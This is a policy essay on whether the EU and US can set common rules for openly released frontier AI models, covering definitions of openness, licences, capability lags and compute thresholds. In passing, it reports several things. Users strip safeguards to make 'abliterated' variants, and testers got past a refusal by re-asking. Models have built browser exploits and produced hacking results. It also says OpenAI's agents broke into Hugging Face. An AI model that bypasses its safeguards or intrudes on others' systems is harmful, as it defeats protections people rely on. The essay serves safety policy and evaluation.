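# Openly released frontier AI models: can the EU and the US set global norms?

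## What openly released frontier models are and why common rules are proposed

An openly released AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Whoever has them can run the model, change it and pass it on without the developer's help. Most such models are too weak to concern regulators. The dispute is over frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and most of the strongest openly released ones come from Chinese companies. In January 2025 one of these companies, DeepSeek, released R1, a model that rivalled the best American systems of the day. That April, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *DeepSeek shows the US and EU the costs of failing to govern*, an essay in which Pan and Verhage (2025) urged the European Union and the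 United States to set a global standard for open models together.

### Downloading a model and renting one

A closed model stays on servers its developer controls, and the public uses it through a website, an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send it requests. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released one model first as a closed model and then openly, within two weeks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says that Kimi K3.1 Pro went live in the company's apps and API in October 2026 and that the full weights would follow by 4 November. Until the weights were out, Moonshot could log any request, block it or close the account behind it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights were then released on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. After that, anyone could run the model on machines that Moonshot has no access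 to.

Not everyone can run a model themselves (host it), because that takes hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), too many for any home computer to hold. Most people who want to use it will rent it from a hosting company, and *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, an ongoing comparison of openly released models by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists 19 providers. More people can run smaller models such as Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth as many. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists the group's August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

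Anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples to change its behaviour. Fine-tuning costs very little compared with the original training, and it can turn a general model into a customer service bot or a tool for automated cyberattacks.

A licence sets the legal terms for using an openly released model. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, published its GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, a short, permissive software licence that allows commercial use, though *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes that the company did not disclose the training data. Other licences forbid particular uses, but these bans are hard to enforce. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its models, and Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway. *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (Özcan, Petropoulos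 and Reddel, 2025), concludes from this case that regulators should worry more about who can technically access the weights than about what the licence permits.

### Why publication cannot be undone

The developer of a closed model can guard against misuse in several ways. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It can also run classifiers (separate programs that screen prompts and answers), monitor accounts, ban users, patch weaknesses as they come to light and, in the worst case, withdraw the model. All of these except the refusal training depend on controlling access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a model permanently removes the protections that depend on access, because copies can circulate and run on private systems that nobody monitors. Only the refusal training remains,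 and it is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), which users can now edit.

Users do edit open models to remove their safeguards. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, count thousands of these "uncensored" or "abliterated" variants on Hugging Face. Hundreds derive from gpt-oss, which OpenAI published in August 2025 after delaying it for extra safety tests. Safeguards can also fail by accident. The paper cites research in which harmless-looking fine-tuning weakened a model's safety training, and standard evaluations often missed the change. Some safeguards can be bypassed without editing the model at all. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

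A developer can still choose what a model is trained on before releasing its weights. Moonshot says it removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On its in-house test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of tasks, the published version solved 81%, and the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Removing the material lowered the score by 9.5 points, a small part of the 57.2 points the upgrade would otherwise have added.

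An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 illustrates the risk. Browser makers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and a fix points to the flaw it repairs. Epoch's researchers gave such fixes for the Firefox browser to GLM-5.3, an openly released model, which turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The developer of a closed model could close the account of a criminal who used it this way, but Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3, can't cut off someone running a downloaded copy.

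### What users gain

AISI's job is to look for dangers, but it also recognises the advantages of openness. An organisation can host an open model itself, send no data to the provider, and adapt the model to its own work. It pays only for computing and need not worry that a supplier will change or retire the model. Researchers can inspect the weights, which some safety research requires, including part of AISI's own. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) adds that companies value being able to train a model on proprietary data without the data leaving their systems.

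Openly released models can be much cheaper to use than closed ones. AISI compared pairs of models on hacking tasks that both models always solved. At advertised prices, Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. Attackers would save the same amount on these tasks by using the open models.

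Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers is disputed. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's AI agents broke into its systems in 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos argues that this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Speed of adaptation seems the right focus for the debate, since a published model reaches both sides on the same day and the advantage goes to whichever side can act on it first.

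### Who leads, and how far behind the frontier they are

Artificial Analysis ranks models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. In November 2026 the best openly released model from each leading developer scored as follows.

| Developer | Country | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| Tencent | China | Hy4 | 35 |
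| DeepSeek | China | V4.1 Flash | 33 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.3 | 32 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling 2 Small | 31 |
| Xiaomi | China | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 30 |
| InclusionAI | China | Ling 3.1 Flash | 30 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Large 4 | 26 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.8 27B | 20 |
| Reflection | US | Beam 1.0 | 18 |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 14 |

The best closed models score far higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra scores about 62, roughly 16 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

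A few weeks earlier, Moonshot's model had scored 55 on the previous version of the same index and the best closed model 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Then Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several tests with harder ones and based 60% of the index on questions or answers that it keeps private. The gap grew from 3 points to 12, with no change in the models. One plausible reason is that developers of open models tune them towards public tests, though the harder questions alone could also have spread the scores. Interconnects' newsletter essay *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open models with similar scores. Rules that rely on benchmark scores are likely to face similar jumps when the benchmarks are revised.

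Several groups measure how many months ago the best closed models were at the level of today's best open model, because a gap in index points is a poor guide to how long a government or a hospital has to prepare. In July 2026 AISI estimated this lag at four to seven months for cyber capabilities, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It gave the models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and also had them attack simulated company networks, one of which takes 32 steps to compromise, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On the short tasks GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the networks it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and because when a run stalls it is unclear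 whether the model lacked hacking skill or could not carry out a long plan. AISI also warns that open models may not repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

AISI's American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reached a similar result for the same model. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 on par with Opus 4.6 in cyber skills and with GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, in overall capabilities, a lag of about six months.

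On 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber gap at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. That is in the upper part of AISI's range, but Epoch used a different index, so the two figures don't show that the gap has widened. For general capability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, compared with about three in its October 2025 estimate. None of these estimates includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out a week after the latest of them. A drafter can reasonably plan on a cyber gap of about half a year, but should not assume that the gap is shrinking steadily.

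### Law, standard and norm

The world has roughly half a year between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and the first open one. At present, each developer decides alone whether to publish a model, and Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for that decision in July 2025. One company can judge a model too dangerous to release while another publishes an equally capable one after minimal testing. National rules offer limited protection because a country that restrains its own developers still receives the models that others put online. This is the basic case for common rules, which could take three forms.

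A law binds developers whether they agree or not, and an authority can punish a breach. The EU's AI Act is the main example for general-purpose models. A technical standard is a written specification of how to do something, such as how to test a model for hacking ability and what to record. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. A norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct that actors follow even where no law compels them. Peers, customers and governments enforce it through their reactions. Some documents fall between these categories, such as the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the binding AI Act.

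OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss illustrates how a norm, a standard and a law would differ. Before releasing the model, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks, as an attacker might, measured the result and concluded that the model was not substantially more dangerous than others already available. Under a norm, every developer of a comparable model would be expected to run a similar test and would face embarrassment if it did not. A standard would specify which malicious tasks to test, how much fine-tuning to do and how to report the scores, so that outsiders could compare developers' results. A law would require the test, determine who sees the results and set a penalty for skipping it.

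Özcan and colleagues report that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. Moonshot's decision to cut hacking material in 2026 is more encouraging, because Moonshot is the leading open developer and no known law required it. But this is one company's choice, and Moonshot itself reported that DeepSeek's rival model scored higher than its own on the same hacking test, at 85.7%.

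### The Pan and Verhage proposal

Pan and Verhage had a different worry. R1 reportedly censored its answers, and they feared that authoritarian governments and others would build on such models and spread the censorship. They also saw a strategy behind Chinese openness. A draft Chinese AI law, written by scholars, provided for support for open-source projects and lighter liability for developers who met certain safety conditions, and an official framework aimed at foreign readers called for sharing AI on open-source terms. In their account, the US was preoccupied with keeping its technology from adversaries, while the EU hesitated over a category it could not define.

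They made four main recommendations to the EU and the US. The first is to officially adopt one definition of open-source AI, such as that of the Open Source Initiative, a Californian non-profit. The second is to form a transatlantic working group that includes companies and outside experts, possibly within an existing body such as the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence. The third is to use existing laws to start a governance framework. The fourth is to pay for alternatives by funding universities and supporting start-ups that build open models free of censorship.

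Several of the premises are now out of date. Pan and Verhage wrote that President Trump had issued no guidance on open-source AI. The US government now promotes it through the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Hedlin wants to reinforce with government purchasing. Safety policy has changed less. According to The Next Web, a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models for cyber risk did not cover open models as of August 2026.

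One assessment of the March 2025 draft of the EU's Code of Practice found little in it to promote open models. Özcan and colleagues think the final text, published that July, allows for how little developers can monitor an open model after release. In their reading, it instead calls for safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

The companies have changed too. The essay's main American example of openness was Meta, with Llama 3.1. Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API, and no Meta model is among the leaders in the table above. DeepSeek, the essay's main Chinese example, is now third among several strong Chinese developers. Businesses in many countries already use these developers' models.

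The recommendation on definitions has held up worst. The G7 now has its own definitions, and a framework based on the Open Source Initiative's definition would miss much of the problem, because that definition requires information about training data that developers such as Z.ai withhold. Such a framework could leave out GLM-5.2, whose hacking skills both AISI and CAISI thought worth measuring. The advice to use existing laws was weak from the start, since the essay found little existing law to use on either side of the Atlantic.

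The call to fund open models holds up better, and Hedlin gives a reason for it that Pan and Verhage did not. If Washington proposes safety rules for open models but has no open model strong enough to be covered by them, Beijing can treat the proposal as a pretext for holding back China's AI industry. A joint proposal from the US and the EU would meet the same suspicion, because the best American entry on the November ranking is 15 points below Moonshot's and the best European entry is 20 points below.

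## Agreeing what counts as open

Pan and Verhage's first request to the EU and the US was for a shared definition of open-source AI. Several existing texts could supply one, but they classify the same models differently because they were written for different purposes. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wanted to protect users' freedoms. EU legislators were deciding which developers to exempt from some paperwork. The White House was describing a security problem, and the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, was trying to stop companies from calling almost anything "open".

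### The Open Source Initiative's two definitions

OSI's older definition, from 1998, covers software. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the program, without discriminating against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, so a licence that bans military or commercial use does not qualify. The program must also come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for making changes. For ordinary software, this is the human-readable text rather than the compiled file that a computer runs.

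A model has no equivalent of source code. Someone who wants to change one can fine-tune the weights or start again from the training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, when the organization took up the problem, nobody had a clear answer about which materials were the preferred form for making changes.

The Open Source Initiative adopted its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, people must be free to use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. Its developer must also release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

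The training data can stay private, but the developer has to describe all of it, list the public parts and where to find them, and list whatever others can obtain from third parties, including for a fee. OSI allowed this partly so that medical AI trained on patient records could qualify. OSI's FAQ is stricter than the definition on one point, since it requires developers to share, not just list, any data that is free to copy and reshare. Anyone who writes OSI's definition into a law or contract should specify which version applies.

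When volunteers tested models against the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) definition of open source AI, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, failed despite having an Apache licence, which OSI approves for software, so an approved licence is not enough to pass. OSI does not certify models and regards these results as a learning exercise.

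### The AI Act's licence and payment tests

Article 53(2) of the AI Act lifts some documentation duties from developers of "free and open-source" models. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training code or training data. The exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk, the Act's label for the most capable ones.

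The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these words. According to its *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

In the guidelines, the European Commission (2025) gives four examples of clauses that disqualify a licence:

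- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on redistribution
- an additional licence above a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for specific uses

Developers can require attribution and use "share-alike" terms, under which anyone who passes on a changed model must do so under the same conditions. They may also verify users' identities for safety reasons if they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

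The guidelines are less clear about safety clauses. Paragraph 80 rules out any restriction on use apart from attribution and share-alike terms, but paragraph 84 allows "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided that the terms are proportionate and objective. OSI allows no such terms. A licence that forbids people to build weapons with a model could therefore count as open source under the EU guidelines but not under OSI's definition.

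The Commission also looks at how the developer makes money. A developer loses the exemption if it gives the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if it offers the model only on its own website, where users pay or see advertisements. Demanding personal data also counts as charging, unless the data serve only the model's security. The developer can sell optional support or a premium version alongside a free download. The French consultancy inno3 warns in *Open Source and AI* that a developer may lose the exemption by offering a paid API. The Commission's examples suggest that the developer would keep it as long as the free download remains, though inno3 is right that the boundary is unclear.

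### The American wording

US policy documents of 2023 and 2024 focused instead on whether a model's weights were widely available. President Biden's executive order on AI, from October 2023, asked for advice on "dual-use foundation models with widely available model weights". It defined dual-use foundation models, roughly, as broadly capable models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do, or easily be modified to do, tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order gave weights posted publicly on the internet as an example of wide availability, and its test did not depend on licences, code or training data.

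The order did not say how many recipients would make availability "wide". In early 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the Commerce Department, asked the public how to define the phrase. Its report that July recommended monitoring the risks of such models and did not call for immediate restrictions. The phrase lost its legal force when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but it is still the only wording of the group that was drafted with the danger as its starting point.

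### The G7's four categories

The G7's digital ministers adopted their *Vision on AI openness opportunities and shared language* in Paris on 29 May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 digital and technology ministers adopted vision document on AI openness opportunities* (2026) lists the seven governments concerned, including the United States and the EU members France, Germany and Italy. Five days later the European Commission cited the document in its open source strategy, *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy* (2026). No other definition of openness in AI has as much support on both sides of the Atlantic. But the G7 (2026) describes it as a "non-binding reference" that leaves national and international rules unchanged.

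The Open Source Initiative (OSI) had a large part in shaping the text. OSI (2026) reports that its staff helped draft it over three months and joined the negotiations, online and in Paris. The ministers kept the meaning of "open source" narrow, which clearly serves OSI's interests.

The G7 ministers treat openness as a spectrum that depends on at least five elements: weights, deployment code (the code needed to run the model), training code, training data and restrictions on use. They ask anyone who calls a model "open" to state at least which components are available and whether restrictions apply. They define four categories, from most to least open.

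In the top category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", the developer releases the weights, both kinds of code and the full training data, free of charge and under an open-source licence.

"Open Source AI" has the same requirements, except that the developer may withhold training data where sharing it is "legally or technically impossible", and must then describe the missing data in detail. This is stricter than OSI's own definition, under which a description can be enough even when the developer could have published the data. It is also looser in one respect, because the G7 requires a description only of the missing data, while OSI requires one of all the data. An editing error in the G7's glossary leaves unclear whether the contents of the description are compulsory, since the sentence listing them reads "must should include". The ambiguity matters little in a voluntary document, but it would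 matter a good deal if a law copied the wording.

"Open Weights" covers models released free of charge with their weights and deployment code under an open-source licence. The developer need not disclose anything about training.

"Weights Available" covers the same materials under a licence that restricts use, for instance by purpose or country, or to non-commercial users. The distinction between these last two categories will probably cause the most confusion, because people commonly call both "open-weight".

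### Five models, tested against each definition

Moonshot wrote its own licence for Kimi K3, the July 2026 predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The licence, on Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* page, lets most people run the model, change it and sell copies. The main exception concerns "Model as a Service" businesses, which rent out access to models and give customers meaningful control over them. If such a business and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million over any 12 consecutive months, it must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose. The threshold applies to total revenue, so a large cloud company exceeds it before selling any access to K3.

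A second clause requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Neither clause applies to use through Moonshot's own products or its certified partners, or to purely internal use, so a hospital group of any size can run K3 for its own staff without owing Moonshot anything.

Willison (2026) points out in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the license for the previous generation, K2, had only the display clause. He credits Moonshot for consistently calling K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". However, K3 does not meet even the G7's definition of "Open Weights".

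Meta's Llama 4, released in 2025, also has its own licence. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission to use the model, and Meta bans a list of uses. The licence grants no rights in the model to people or companies based in the EU, although they may use products that others build on it.

The other three models have standard licences. GLM-5.2 uses the MIT licence, and IBM's Granite models use the Apache licence. IBM documents Granite's training but does not publish the training code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, publishes the code and data for OLMo as well as the weights.

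| Model | Licence | OSI software definition (licence only) | OSI AI definition | AI Act, Article 53(2) | US wording: weights widely available | G7 category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Apache 2.0 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Yes | Open Source AI with Open Data |
| Granite | Apache 2.0 | Pass | Fail: no training code | Pass | Yes | Open Weights |
| GLM-5.2 | MIT | Pass | Fail: training data undisclosed | Pass | Yes | Open Weights |
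| Kimi K3 | Moonshot's own | Fail: hosting clause | Fail | Fail: separate commercial licence | Yes | Weights Available |
| Llama 4 | Meta's own | Fail: banned uses, user threshold | Fail | Fail: user threshold, EU exclusion | Yes | Weights Available |

The AI Act column covers only the licence, payment and publication conditions. Any of these models that carried systemic risk would lose the exemption even if it met those conditions. The US column leaves out whether a model is capable enough to be "dual-use", and OLMo may well not be.

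Granite and GLM-5.2 get the same result in every column, so IBM gains nothing for documenting its training. A finer scale, such as the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, would separate them. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025), the framework has three tiers and grades a project on around 17 components.

The G7's scale also combines how much the developer publishes with how freely others may use it, and a restrictive licence outweighs any amount of disclosure. For example, OSI's volunteers thought that BLOOM, a multilingual model that a large research collaboration released in 2022, would probably pass their test if its licence changed. But the licence forbids a list of harmful uses, which puts BLOOM in the scale's bottom category with Kimi K3. Under the Commission's guidelines, the same restrictions might be acceptable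 as safety terms.

### What turns on the label

Under EU law, a developer whose model qualifies as open source is exempt from some documentation duties and, if it is based outside the EU, from appointing a representative there. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* sets out the duties that remain, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. The exemptions don't cover the most capable models, so the open source label has little legal value for frontier developers.

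Public money could matter more. The Commission estimates that the EU spends €264 billion a year, mostly on proprietary American IT products and services. Campaigners want some of that to go to open alternatives, and in June 2026 they had a mixed result. In *EU Tech Sovereignty* (2026), the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) welcomed the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act's "Free Software first" principle for buying cloud and AI software. CNLL, the French association of free-software companies, was less pleased. It compared the adopted proposal with a draft from late May and reported in *European open source strategy* (2026) that the principle had been reduced to a duty to encourage open source, with broad exceptions.

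CNLL's account is the more useful of the two because it records the change in wording. Even the weaker duty is only a proposal. OpenUK (2026), a British industry body, expects the dispute over it to last well into 2027. It also reports that a revision of the EU's procurement directive, where a preference for open source would have real force, was delayed from July to September 2026.

If a preference does become law, someone will have to decide whether it covers models. The Commission's strategy uses OSI's software definition of open source, which depends on source code and does not settle what a developer must release with a set of weights. *Europe and Open Source AI*, a policy paper from August 2026, recommends OSI's AI definition as the minimum for EU funding, with rewards for greater openness under the Linux Foundation's framework and another standard. OLMo would qualify for the funding,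 but GLM-5.2 and Granite would not.

The label also affects reputation and sales. Developers gain goodwill by calling a model open, but they also want income from it, and Moonshot designed its licence to secure that income. Most customers will reach K3 through a hosting company, and Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* says almost every cloud platform that resells models is already over the $20 million threshold. Moonshot has since sought a share of revenue from large American cloud companies, according to Outlook Business' *China's Moonshot seeks revenue-sharing deals with US tech giants*. The Chinese IT firm Chinasoft International has confirmed that it has a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot.

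On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's prices. Either high running costs or revenue sharing could explain the matching prices. Either way, a buyer who takes "open" to mean that hosts compete freely on price may be disappointed.

### Strict or loose

The argument for a strict definition is that the word "open" misleads people. Inno3 objects that the AI Act's definition guarantees neither access to training data nor any practical chance of reproducing a model, and that it invites "open washing", or advertising a restricted model as open. Inno3's example is Llama, but the Commission's guidelines have largely dealt with that case by listing Meta's user threshold as a disqualifying clause.

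The complaint about data still stands. EU legislators justified the exemption by saying that open models are highly transparent, but the Commission concedes in its guidelines that an open release need not reveal much about the training data. This matters for safety because outsiders with the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro can test how well it hacks, but they would need the training data, or the code that filtered it, to confirm that Moonshot removed the hacking material. An attacker could also use that disclosure to learn what to put back.

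The argument for a looser definition starts from how few models meet a strict one. *The G7 on Open Source vs Open Weights*, by the analyst firm RedMonk, applies the G7's categories to 40 downloadable models. It classes half as Weights Available, half as Open Weights, and none as Open Source AI of either kind. RedMonk left out OLMo and Pythia because they are not competitive with the others. A subsidy or purchasing rule reserved for open-source AI would therefore have few strong models to support. It could also exclude Mistral, whose open-weight models the Commission presents as a sovereign alternative to closed systems.

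Copyright law is another argument against requiring developers to release all their training data. The EU's copyright exceptions let developers train on protected material but not redistribute it, as All Things Open points out. Requiring them to release everything would push them into breaking the law or using much smaller datasets. The G7 avoids this by exempting data that is legally impossible to share, but much of the web is under copyright, so the exemption could cover most of a large model's training data. So in practice, meeting the G7's data rule may depend on how well developers describe their data. Developers will resist giving detailed descriptions too, probably in part because a full list of sources would show copyright holders whom to sue.

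On balance, the strict side has the better claim to the term "open source", because without the data and training code a user cannot rebuild the model or find out what went into it. The practical objection is much weaker once the models that fall short have another respectable name. RedMonk expects "open weights" to become that name and "open source AI" to fall out of use. A transatlantic agreement could adopt the G7's labels for marketing and procurement, correct the glossary, and leave OSI's definition to funders of research models.

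### Whether safety law needs the term

The relevant column of the table for safety rules is the US one, which has five "Yes" entries. Meta's list of banned uses matters to a bank, but it does little to stop a ransomware gang, which can misuse Llama 4 as freely as GLM-5.2. OSI never intended its definition as a basis for safety rules, and it describes the regulation of AI development and use as a separate conversation.

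Tying safety duties to the open-source label would also create bad incentives. If a law exempted open-source models from testing, developers could avoid the tests by choosing the MIT licence, and a developer that added a ban on weapons work might lose the exemption. If the law instead required tests only for open-source models, a developer could avoid them by adding a hosting clause like Moonshot's, which would not make the downloadable file any less dangerous. The AI Act avoids the first problem for the most capable models, because their developers have the full set of duties under any licence.

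Some would go further and also drop the distinction between open and closed models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official, calls for testing standards that any model could pass or fail, "large or small, open-weight or closed, American or foreign". Common tests make sense because they allow comparisons. But a law still has to distinguish models whose weights are public, because developers cannot take back weights they have published.

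The licence still has one modest use in safety policy. Its hosting clause gives Moonshot a contract with each large host, and Moonshot could add safety conditions to those contracts. However, governments can already regulate large hosts directly, and Moonshot cannot enforce the clause against people who run the model in secret.

A standard could therefore apply to any model whose weights the developer makes available for the public to download, under any licence and at any price. "At any price" is necessary because all four G7 categories assume a free release, so a developer that sold its weights to all comers would fall outside them. The drafter would have three further cases to settle:

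- **Restricted releases.** In 2023 Meta gave the first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and the weights were circulating online about a week later. A registration form should not take a release outside the rules, and neither should a long list of approved recipients.
- **Theft.** Stolen weights are as dangerous as published ones, but the developer has not chosen to release them. Duties to keep weights secure fit this case better than duties about publication.
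- **Timing.** Moonshot released K3, like K3.1 Pro after it, first as a closed model and then openly, 11 days later. A duty to test for misuse by people who hold the weights has to apply before the upload, while the developer can still decide against it.

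## Choosing which models carry safety duties and what those duties are

A standard that placed safety duties on every downloadable model would cover far too many. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, and that some of its ten most downloaded models were about 400 times larger than others. Most of the 200,000 are too weak to be worth testing, so whoever drafts the standard needs a threshold. The main candidates are the amount of computation used to train a model and the dangerous tasks the finished model can do.

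### Counting training compute

The usual unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication. For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, a common estimate is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the model takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the model afterwards takes about four more.

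Many large models are "mixtures of experts". They consist of many sub-networks, and only a few of these process any given token, so the formula counts only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, uses all its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion:

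6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. Of two older models, Llama 3.1 405B used almost four times that amount and DeepSeek-V3 about a third of it, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed Llama on most of the benchmarks the company ran.

Total parameter count is not enough to estimate a current model's training compute, which also depends on the number of active parameters and training tokens. GLM-5.3 has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. If both models had the same share of active parameters as DeepSeek's (5.5%) and were trained on the same 14.8 trillion tokens, GLM-5.3 would have taken about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of the AI Act's threshold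 of 10^25. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have taken about 1.4 × 10^25, somewhat above the threshold.

Neither figure is a sound estimate. Z.ai's model would have crossed the threshold with the same share of active parameters if it had been trained on 43 trillion tokens, and Moonshot's would have stayed below it if less than 4% of its parameters were active. A standard could end the guesswork by requiring large developers to publish how many active parameters their models have and how many tokens they were trained on.

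### How capable models stay below the line

Efficient design is one way to get a strong model from little compute, as DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. Another is post-training, the later stage in which a developer refines a finished base model, for example by rewarding it for solving problems. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the unchanged base of GLM-5.2 and attributes the whole improvement to post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A compute estimate based on the base model's training data would therefore be the same for both models. But Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Drafters can and should count post-training compute too, but a small addition to the total can evidently bring a large gain in one dangerous skill.

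Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, also lowers the compute count. The developer gets some of the benefit of the other model's training, but none of that compute appears in its own total. Researchers at the data-analysis firm Graphistry found that GLM-5.2's answers were unusually similar to those of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The news site DIGIT describes this as consistent with distillation but not proof of it.

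Compute thresholds still have two advantages. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training begins, so a regulator can know about a large model months before anyone can test it. The figure also doesn't depend on a tester's skill.

### What capability tests cost and miss

A capability threshold depends on what a model can do in a test. In July 2026, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3's hacking ability while the model was still closed. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that measures how far a model gets from a known flaw towards a complete attack. It contains 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, taking control of the target, in any of 41 samples, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average.

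The institutes also ran K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

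Ten attempts are too few to estimate a model's success rate precisely. One success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. An attacker can also keep trying, and at a true rate of 10%, ten tries give a 65% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, failed attempts might set off alarms, which the simulation does not penalise.

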